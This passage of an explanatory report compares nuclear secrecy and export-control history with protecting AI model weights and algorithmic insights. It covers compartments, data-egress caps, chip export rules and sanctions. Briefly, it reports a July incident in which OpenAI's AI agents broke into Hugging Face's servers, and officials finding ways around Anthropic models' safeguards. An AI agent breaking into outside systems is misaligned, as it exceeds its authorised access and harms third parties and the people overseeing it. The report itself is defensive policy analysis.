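Congress responded by creating a partly independent agency to run the laboratories, one of the two options the panel had proposed. But change was slow, and when two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, Rudman complained that the department had done little about his recommendations, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

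### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The government's search for a spy was too narrow from the start. In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads. Investigators opened an inquiry into only one of the seven and looked only at bomb designers in the national laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board pointed out that military offices and private contractors had also held the information for more than a decade. The inquiry led to Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan, and Los Alamos fired him in March 1999.

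Investigators never showed that Lee had given China anything, but they found his tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secret information, some of which carried a possible life sentence. The government argued that he was too dangerous to release and held him in solitary confinement for most of the next nine months.

The case ended on 13 September 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape without permission and the government dropped the other 58. The US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records a sentence of 278 days, which Lee had already served. In return, he agreed to answer questions under oath about what had happened to the tapes, six hours a day for ten days.

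Judge James Parker then apologised to Lee for "the unfair manner" in which the government had held him. He told the court that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", as quoted in ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, Freeh defended the plea deal as the government's chance to find out what had happened to the codes. That was a reasonable aim, since seven tapes were missing. But a senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2000) doubted the questioning was worth much, because Lee's lawyers could have been expected to offer the same information before any deal. The government had also agreed to free a man it had recently described as a grave danger. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over press leaks.

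Lee's violations of the rules were serious. The laboratory's computers had logged his transfers, but the laboratory had no working way to deal with a breach while it was still small. By the time the government acted, it could no longer recover the tapes and was treating Lee as a spy without the evidence to prove he was one.

### What the crackdown cost Los Alamos

The damage to recruitment began well before the indictment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory Fellows' *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1999). In February 1999 the laboratory chose five people, all foreign, for its most prestigious fellowships for young scientists. Three declined, including the top two, who told their sponsors they did so because of the situation at Los Alamos. Several foreign researchers already on staff left for other jobs, and others lost access to their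 own offices.

The laboratory could not simply hire Americans instead. When it advertised a junior research post in nuclear materials, none of the 24 applicants was a US citizen.

The Fellows were senior scientists who wanted to keep their foreign colleagues, so they had reason to stress the harm. Their security argument still seems right. The foreign staff worked only on unclassified research and could have obtained classified information only if a cleared American broke the rules or the barriers around it failed. Restricting them therefore did little to reduce the risk from the people who had access to the secrets.

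Many Asian American scientists felt under suspicion too, although they were citizens and had clearances. Raymond Ng, an engineer at Sandia, described "a lot of fear and concern" in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs’ Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*. In the Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*, a Los Alamos physicist told of a Chinese American colleague who retired early and gave up classified work. The Department of Energy set up a task force against racial profiling, which some of the scientists found helpful.

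Democracy Now! reported that two scholarly associations urged Asian Americans not to work at the laboratories. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000), citing The New York Times, reported that by July 2000 fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying to Los Alamos or accepting jobs there. None of these accounts separates the effect of Lee's prosecution from that of the new restrictions, and scientists probably reacted to both.

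A later commission on the Energy Department's laboratories concluded that the department's policies risked undermining security as well as science, according to a summary by the American Physical Society. If such policies keep a weapons laboratory from hiring good scientists, it will eventually have less worth protecting.

### Compartments in an AI company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make Groves's rule the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. A company that cannot confine an idea to one place can at least reduce the number of people and computers that have all of it.

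Compartments become formal at level 3 of the scale. Each has a list of authorised people, a code name and its own confidentiality agreement, and software monitors what passes between them. At level 4, the company encrypts each compartment separately and requires two people to be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive insights. Employees have to report certain relationships and submit publications for review. They also have to take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding.

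Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how the whole organisation works at levels 4 and 5. They think protecting insights conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company has to restrict conversations and documents as well as a file.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that when fewer people can see a research problem, fewer can help solve it, and that researchers who are annoyed enough by the rules can leave for a competitor. Groves's scientists had no such competitor to join, and they were working during a war. Brundage also thinks a company could not require government clearances for everyone, because so many of its essential staff are not American citizens. Los Alamos could keep its foreign scientists on unclassified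 work, but foreign staff at an AI company may be working on its most valuable secrets.

AI tools create a problem that Groves did not have. An internal coding assistant may have access to all of a company's code, and could inadvertently reveal one team's secret method to an engineer on another team who asks for help and doesn't realise the method is secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. To prevent it, the company would have to limit the assistant to its user's own access, which would also make it less useful.

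Some senior researchers will still need access to several compartments, as Fuchs's colleagues did. Compartments therefore protect a company less against these few people, whom a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit, than against its ordinary employees.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Weights are much better suited to this kind of protection because hardly anyone needs to handle the file. Customers send questions and receive answers, and Brundage points out that the company's own researchers can do almost all their work the same way. The company can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, monitor connections to those servers and require several people to approve any copy.

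A company can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold its model weights. An ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer two terabytes of weights in under half an hour. If the company capped outgoing data at one gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take about five and a half years. The servers could still answer many customers, because a gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of text.

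The cap only has to make stealing the model take longer than the model takes to lose its value. If rivals publish an equally good model within three months, a thief would need to take more than 20 gigabytes a day to gain anything, and the company would have three months to notice. A company with a thousand such servers would also have to limit their combined output or check what was leaving, because together they could send out a thousand gigabytes a day, enough to copy the whole file in two days.

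Brundage admits that such a system is hard to build, but he has not seen an argument that it is impossible. Some of the hardware he hopes for did not yet work at the scale of a large model when he wrote in 2025. A cap also does not prevent distillation, because the copied answers leave as ordinary text.

An idea that fits into a 500-character note would use one two-millionth of the day's allowance, and an employee could also memorise it. For this reason Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would focus on the weights of the most capable models. That seems a sensible priority for a company that cannot do everything, though it means accepting that rivals will learn many of the company's methods. An insight that would help a rival for years may still deserve its own small compartment.

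### What companies did in 2026

AI companies have started to look somewhat more like weapons laboratories. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles that close off parts of OpenAI's offices. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

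The companies are also hiring people with counterintelligence experience. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it vets employees strictly and monitors them for signs of insider risk.

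Nobody outside the companies can tell how well these measures work. Walls and turnstiles are the easiest to see, and Rudman's panel found that the weapons laboratories were good at those but bad at the rest. The hidden recorder at OpenAI is mixed evidence about its security, because the conference room had no camera but staff found the device within about two days.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial in a race where American companies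 are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The six-week delay is nearly half as long as the three-month lead that the best public closed model had over the best open-weight one. It protects the next model for that time, because the weights don't exist yet, but it doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has. Six weeks is probably long enough to give fewer people access or to tighten limits on outgoing data. It is too short for the strongest measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, such as shielded buildings and a full vetting system, which they advise companies to start planning years ahead.

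### Secrecy and dissent

Rules that stop people from leaking secrets can also stop them from raising concerns. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender. Secrecy rules barred them from publishing it, so they sent it through official channels, but Truman never saw it.

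OpenAI fired three safety researchers and initially said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October 2026, after the three had published a letter about their dismissal, the company accused them of a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

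The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports Korbak's account that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI itself had brought in METR, and Korbak said that talking to it was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

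Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. OpenAI may have been sincerely enforcing a real rule. Even so, other employees may have become more cautious about speaking to evaluators, as the three say they fear.

Vague secrecy rules make people more reluctant to share information. In 1999 the Los Alamos National Laboratory Fellows complained that the government was defining "sensitive" information so broadly that it could cover almost anything, and predicted that nearly every scientist there would become more guarded. A company can avoid some of this reluctance by writing down what employees may tell an outside evaluator and who can approve disclosing anything else.

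Security also suffers when staff stay silent or their warnings are ignored, as Frits Veerman's warning about Khan was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their level 2 security measures, alongside disk encryption and staff training.

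## Export controls, interdiction and prosecution

Once Khan had left for Pakistan with his copied drawings, security rules at a Dutch laboratory could no longer protect them. Governments could still stop him from buying parts, seize shipments to him or his customers, and prosecute the people who helped him. They did some of each over the next three decades, but usually changed their laws only after a buyer had exposed a gap.

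### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its lists

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, its members agreed to require inspection of the nuclear equipment they exported and to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

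This approach worked best for things that few countries could make. France had a contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, which would have given it plutonium, but pulled out in 1978 under heavy American pressure. Very few other countries could have built one. Khan could buy his centrifuge plant in pieces, so it had no single supplier.

After 1978 the group did not meet again until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq were uncovering a weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment in Western Europe. In 1992 the group adopted a second list, of about 65 dual-use goods. It included the inverters that Pakistan had bought in Britain 14 years earlier and the maraging steel that Iraq had ordered from Austria in 1988.

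An export control list can only cover goods that somebody has already thought of. Germany and the United States therefore added catch-all controls in the early 1990s, which require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer wants it for a forbidden use. Ordinary sales of items such as vacuum valves still need no licence. But catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows, and Khan's buyers had a believable story about a textile mill. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require its members to adopt catch-all controls until 2004.

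In April 2004, two months after Khan's confession, the United Nations Security Council tried to reach countries outside the group by adopting Resolution 1540. It requires every state to make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports and goods in transit. It sets no penalty for states that pass weak laws or fail to enforce them. The United Arab Emirates, where the network had its hub, passed an export control law in 2007. Malaysia, where SCOPE had made the network's centrifuge parts, did not pass one until 2010.

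Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also made an exception to their own rules for a friendly country. In 2008, the United States persuaded them to exempt India from the group's main condition of sale, even though the group was created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

### How much the controls achieved

The effect of export controls is hard to measure because their clearest successes are purchases that nobody attempted. The best official judgement comes from a United Nations panel of experts, which found in 2012 that sanctions, including bans on the sale of nuclear goods, were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items. The panel also found that Iran was still enriching uranium.

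The long-term record is consistent with the view that export controls delay nuclear programs. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models since Khan's network first supplied it, according to RUSI. In 2010, an American visitor saw a North Korean plant that appeared to have around 2,000 centrifuges running. Both countries relied heavily on their own covert purchasing, using methods Khan developed in the 1970s. Nobody has shown how many years the controls delayed them.

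Price is a more direct sign. Khan charged his customers a premium, even though some of the equipment he sold was so poor that he had to send replacements. RUSI recounts that the CIA believed he had charged Libya $100 million, and that the Libyans, when confronted with that figure, said they thought the price was $200 million. The markup on smuggled AI chips is a similar sign, though a government that wants the goods badly enough will pay it.

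Sceptics argue that a determined state can build centrifuges without a supplier like Khan. RUSI notes that more information is now public and that more factories can make the parts. If so, nuclear export controls will probably keep getting weaker. The same has not yet happened with advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make. In this respect, chips are more like the French reprocessing plant than the valves and inverters.

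### The American rule of November 2026

The newest American chip control is in effect a catch-all for rented computers. It took effect on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and the rule takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

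American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the original exporter suspected nothing. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

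The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The bureau regards these five countries as likely places for diversion, and warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls. Megaspeed, which had a Singapore owner and put its servers in Southeast Asia, would have met both conditions for needing a licence.

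The threshold is fairly high. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American chip controls use. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so a data centre could supply about 750 of them without reaching the threshold. The bureau adds together data centres that work as one system, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing up an order.

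Seven hundred and fifty H100s are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they could run about two dozen copies of a stolen one if its weights take up two terabytes. The rule is therefore much better suited to stopping a Chinese developer from training on rented chips, with or without a stolen algorithmic insight, than to stopping a thief from using stolen weights.

The same rule removed an export category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created the category for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporting such weights to most countries would have required a licence. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so its formal end changed little in practice. Oddly, the bureau lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers that justify its new controls on computing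 power.

Losing that category matters less than it may seem, because spies do not apply for licences and copying a company's weights was already a crime. A weights rule would mainly have bound honest developers. But officials could have made good security a condition of licensing the copies those developers place in foreign data centres. Those copies are among the easier ones for a thief to reach, and the new chip rule does not require anyone to protect them.

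The government can also restrict a model without a general rule about weights. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said that it would "abruptly disable" its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) attributes this to a government order to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

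This was quick and thorough compared with anything the Nuclear Suppliers Group ever did. It was also very disruptive, because American customers lost the models too, only days after Anthropic had released them. The order worked because the weights were still on servers Anthropic controlled, and it would have had no effect on a stolen copy.

### China's draft controls on frontier models

China has moved towards controlling weights just as the United States dropped its own rule. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's reasons include the danger that others will use AI to write malicious code for attacks on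 infrastructure.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft's thresholds for large models, based on a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and models ranked in the world's top ten for capability. It would ban the export of any large model trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size.

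The training threshold is the same one the United States had used. A fixed threshold covers less each year as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10^26 operations one year would need about a ninth of that two years later. The top-ten test does not have this weakness, but someone has to decide which ranking to use.

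Technology counts as an export only if it leaves China. Deploying a restricted model overseas therefore counts, but letting foreigners use it through an API does not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In practice, this restricts the movement of weights, since a company has to send the weights abroad to run the model on computers there.

The draft is much less strict about publication. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the commerce ministry as promising near-automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology and an exemption for technology that is already public. A Chinese developer might therefore face closer scrutiny for installing a model on one foreign customer's computers than for publishing its weights to the world. This makes little sense as a way to keep frontier weights from spreading, but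 more sense as a way for the government to know what its companies are sending abroad and to keep the power to refuse permission.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final list by early December. Companies already have to register before they export anything on the draft list. The CCTV-affiliated account said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source and license their models overseas. American agencies accuse both companies of distilling American models. If the agencies are right, some of what China now licenses for export came from abroad.

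### The seizure of the BBC China

Interdiction means stopping a shipment on its way to the buyer. In the best-known nuclear case, a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, was carrying cargo from Dubai to Tripoli. After passing through the Suez Canal, it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. Workers unloaded five, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the factory in Malaysia.

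The United States and Britain found the five containers on the cargo ship because they had followed the network for years and, by 2003, had sources inside it. After the seizure, officials could confront Libya and Pakistan with physical evidence instead of quoting secret reports, which might have exposed those sources.

The operation did not catch everything. The intercepted shipment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and electrical equipment from a Turkish supplier still reached the Libyan programme on the same ship.

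Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programmes. It had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, seven months before the seizure, partly because it wanted an end to economic sanctions, so the seizure did not prompt the talks. RUSI makes a more modest claim that seems right: the seizure showed how much the West knew and left Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, with fewer options. He could no longer expect anyone to believe a partial confession.

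### Whether the agencies waited too long

American intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network by 2000, but the ship did not stop at Taranto until 2003. In between, the network made some of its most serious transfers. According to RUSI, it delivered about two dozen centrifuges to North Korea around 2000. It also sent Libya uranium gas ready for enrichment and then, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents describing a nuclear weapon.

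Officials had a reasonable argument for waiting. If they had arrested one supplier in 2000, the rest would have learned they were being watched, and Khan could have replaced that supplier, as he did others. Pakistan's government was also unlikely to act against a national hero based only on hints. In September 2003, CIA director George Tenet showed President Musharraf detailed evidence, and Khan confessed within five months.

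The journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz argue in *Fallout* (2011) that the CIA watched for far too long while the most dangerous material spread. Their case is strongest for the weapon designs on the Tinners' computers. Investigators never learned how many copies of the designs existed, so nobody can say which copies an earlier arrest would have prevented. By contrast, the centrifuge parts that reached Libya while the agencies waited did little lasting harm, because Libya surrendered its equipment and the United States flew much of it to Tennessee in January 2004.

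Waiting is therefore less risky with equipment than with files. An agency that discovered a thief inside an AI company might also want to watch, in order to learn who was behind the theft. But each day of watching would give the thief another chance to copy the weights, and the copies could not be collected afterward as Libya's equipment was when it was flown to Tennessee.

### Why a file has no cargo to seize

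A stolen weight file would be harder to intercept than a shipment of nuclear parts. A container takes weeks to travel from Malaysia to Libya, and officials can trace it by its number, carrier and list of ports. A weight file may take hours to cross the internet, in encrypted pieces that look like any other traffic to the companies that carry them. Seizing the parts at Taranto also kept them from Libya, whereas a thief whose file was intercepted could send it again.

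For model weights, the closest thing to a port is the point where data leaves the developer's servers. The developer can inspect or limit traffic there, but this is the owner's own security measure, and it has to work before anyone knows a theft is under way. Police can later seize a server that holds a stolen copy. This would be worth doing in the first few hours, when there may be only one copy, but its value falls quickly after that unless the thief is renting out the model from that server.

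Interdiction carries over much better to chips. Seizing a server deprives the buyer of it, and someone has to get a replacement past customs. But illicitchip shipments are harder to recognize because chips have so many lawful uses and destinations. Centrifuge parts on a ship to Tripoli gave officials good grounds to act, while a crate of Nvidia servers arriving in Malaysia looks like ordinary trade.

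A suspicious cargo may turn out to be legal. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the So San, a ship carrying North Korean missiles under sacks of cement, but the United States let it continue to Yemen because no law forbade the sale. An American official who stopped servers bound for Singapore in 2024 could have had the same problem. The new licence requirement for the five countries helps because customs officers can check for a licence.

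### Light sentences for the Khan network

Few of the people in Khan's network spent long in prison, and Khan never stood trial in person. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years for trying to obtain secrets by letter after he had left the Netherlands. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons, and prosecutors did not try him again.

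| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Pardoned in Pakistan in 2004, then under house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Organiser and money manager | Held in Malaysia for four years without trial |
| Henk Slebos | Dutch supplier to Pakistan | One year in 2005, eight months of it suspended, and a fine |
| Gerhard Wisser | German businessman in South Africa | 18 years in 2007, all suspended |
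| Gotthard Lerch | German supplier | Five and a half years in 2008, less time already spent in custody |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Swiss suppliers | 50 and 41 months in 2012, which they had already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Swiss supplier | Two years in 2012, suspended |

The Slebos case shows that a mild sentence could do little to deter a supplier. He had studied in Delft, as Khan had, and in the 1980s a Dutch court convicted him of sending a measuring instrument to Pakistan without a licence. On appeal he received a suspended sentence and a fine. His 2005 conviction was for exports to Pakistan between 1999 and 2002, more than a decade after the earlier case.

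The sentences were light partly because many courts saw export offences as paperwork violations, and partly because of secrecy. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 over intelligence material that the defence had not seen. In the Tinner case, the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence, and the defendants had worked for the CIA. The intelligence that exposed the network often made its members hard to convict, as had happened with Theodore Hall in 1951.

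American prosecutors of chip smugglers have an easier job, because they can prove the offence from invoices and shipping records without a secret source. They can also seek up to 20 years in prison for a wilful export violation. Prosecuting theft from an AI company is less promising. Ding's 12-month sentence is close to what Slebos received, though the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

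Arrests also come late. Ding was arrested three months after he downloaded Google's files to his own computer, which is fast compared with the nuclear cases. But stealing the best public model in December 2026 would also have given a thief a lead of about three months.

### Sanctions on the companies around Ding

A court in California could punish Ding but not his backers in China. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded; the company behind MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme; and three connected investment entities. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

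The legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which applies to significant thefts of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. Ding began copying before that date and continued after it. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out the penalties for the MiraclePlus funds. The United States blocks any of their property within its reach and bars them from payments through its banks. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

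These measures need less proof than a prosecution. The State Department imposed sanctions two months after a judge threw out the espionage counts against Ding. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. It said it included MiraclePlus because of the investment. An investor that believed Ding's account of his own experience could therefore face much the same penalty as one that knew about the files.

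Other Chinese investors, especially those who hope to raise money from Americans, now have a reason to ask what a former Google engineer is bringing with him, and that may be the aim. A fund that deals only in Chinese currency with Chinese companies has much less to lose. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", promised unspecified countermeasures, and denied that the country's progress in AI owed anything to stolen secrets.

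Sanctions came slowly in the nuclear case. The United States imposed them on 13 people and three companies from the Khan network in January 2009, almost five years after Khan had confessed and when the network no longer existed. It acted against Zhisuan two years and ten months after Ding's last known download, which was faster but still long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

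### When the measures worked together

A German case from 2003 shows export controls, interdiction and prosecution reinforcing one another. Optronic, a small company, wanted to export 22 tonnes of strong aluminium tubes, supposedly for a Chinese aircraft maker. German officials suspected that North Korea wanted them for centrifuges and refused to allow the sale. The owner shipped them anyway. In April the authorities had the tubes taken off a French-owned ship in Egypt, and a German court later sentenced the owner to four years in prison.

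Each step depended on the one before it. Officials learned of the order from the company's enquiry. Their refusal made the export illegal, which gave them grounds to stop the ship. The refusal also made the trial simple, because the owner could not claim ignorance. Many suppliers to Pakistan in the 1970s had never received a refusal, so there was little to charge them with.

Each measure did much less without the others. Export controls raised prices and caused delays but did not stop Pakistan. Prosecutions punished a few suppliers after the goods had arrived. The seizure at Taranto mattered so much because intelligence officers had found the right containers and diplomats were already talking to Libya. Even a well-run operation had limits, since North Korea still built its centrifuges with tubes from elsewhere.

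The American government can use export controls, interdiction and prosecution against chip smuggling, and the November rule gives it a better chance of combining them. Officials could warn a data centre in Malaysia in writing about a particular customer, which would make it much easier to prove later that the data centre's owner knew. Stolen weights cannot be interdicted in the same way. A government can penalise the thief and the thief's investors and limit the supply of chips for running the model, but the stolen copy will keep working in the meantime.

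## Whether nuclear history is a sound guide to protecting model weights

The case for guarding model weights the way governments guard nuclear secrets is an argument by analogy. It depends on four assumptions:

1. Nuclear weapons spread because secrets and equipment leaked.
2. Only nine states have the bomb because governments controlled those secrets and that equipment.
3. The known cases are typical of nuclear theft and smuggling as a whole.
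4. AI companies resemble the organisations that held nuclear secrets.

### Whether weapons spread because of leaks

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department, thinks leaks mattered less than governments believed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could cover. He drew on the history of about twenty national programmes, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and formerly secret American and British government studies.

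In 1960 the contractor Union Carbide assumed that a country with little industry would need foreign help. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that this was true then but stopped being true during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic machine stayed the same while ordinary factories improved. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency when Khan's network collapsed, largely agrees with Kemp. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he cites a different count from the same study, that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help.

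Other specialists start from the opposite view. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both just published books on nuclear suppliers, stated that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely create their programmes alone. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different countries. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb, while Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all had help. The abilities of Italian engineers are weak evidence of what Libyan engineers could have done, and Kemp himself names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. However, Pakistan's use of stolen drawings doesn't prove that it needed them.

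Pakistan might even have done better without the stolen plans. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that nuclear help can slow the programme that receives it. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he applies this argument to Khan's network, pointing out that Khan stole incomplete and partly wrong plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue them. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple home-grown programmes.

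Comparing six years with two is unfair because Pakistan was trying to build a more difficult machine. Montgomery's second argument does not depend on that comparison. Khan's customers all used similar parts, so an intelligence service that had learned to recognise one customer's orders could recognise the others'. He concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was a success for non-proliferation. This seems too generous, since Pakistan and North Korea both ended up enriching uranium, though North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium and so owed little to Khan.

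Montgomery also comes closest to answering Kemp on export controls, because he gives them some of the credit for making the parts hard to buy and the buyers easy to spot. Kemp does not want to abolish controls either. He accepts that they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, but he denies that they can keep a capable, determined state from building a simple centrifuge.

AI developers can also build their own models rather than steal weights, and little prevents them. Moonshot trained a model about three months behind the best public one, though American agencies say it had help from distillation. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) makes an argument much like Kemp's. Once a developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, so controls weaken even if nobody changes the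 policy. Sytsma thinks governments should use the limited time that controls provide to build defences against the harm itself.

The barrier to matching a frontier model is falling much faster than the barrier to building centrifuges did. If better methods keep raising efficiency threefold a year, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later, and cheaper chips would lower that further. The centrifuge barrier Kemp describes took at least a decade to fall.

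Kemp's argument applies to AI only where what someone wants stays the same. A simple centrifuge was enough for a bomb in 1965 and still is. A criminal gang that wants a model for one particular kind of attack can wait until such a model is cheap or free, and Anthropic's security will not prevent that. A government that wants the best model in the world cannot get it by waiting, because by then there will be a better one, so theft keeps its value to that government however easy older models become to build.

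### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. SIPRI (2026), the Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, counts nine. Controls on secrets and equipment are a poor explanation for most of the difference, because many of the countries Kennedy's advisers worried about could have built a bomb. The advisers' list included Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany.

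Carl Robichaud's essay in *Asterisk* argues that most such countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. He gives four reasons:

- The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up the idea.
- Inspections and export rules made a bomb slower and riskier to build.
- Cheats faced sanctions or, in Iraq and Syria, Israeli air strikes.
- Most governments came to regard acquiring nuclear weapons as wrong.

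Kemp thinks the last of these may have mattered most. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb in case they ever want one, and he regards most of them as content with that.

They made that decision under outside pressure. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) describes how the United States went to extraordinary lengths to stop the spread of the bomb, combining treaties, alliances, sanctions and the threat of force in a single effort.

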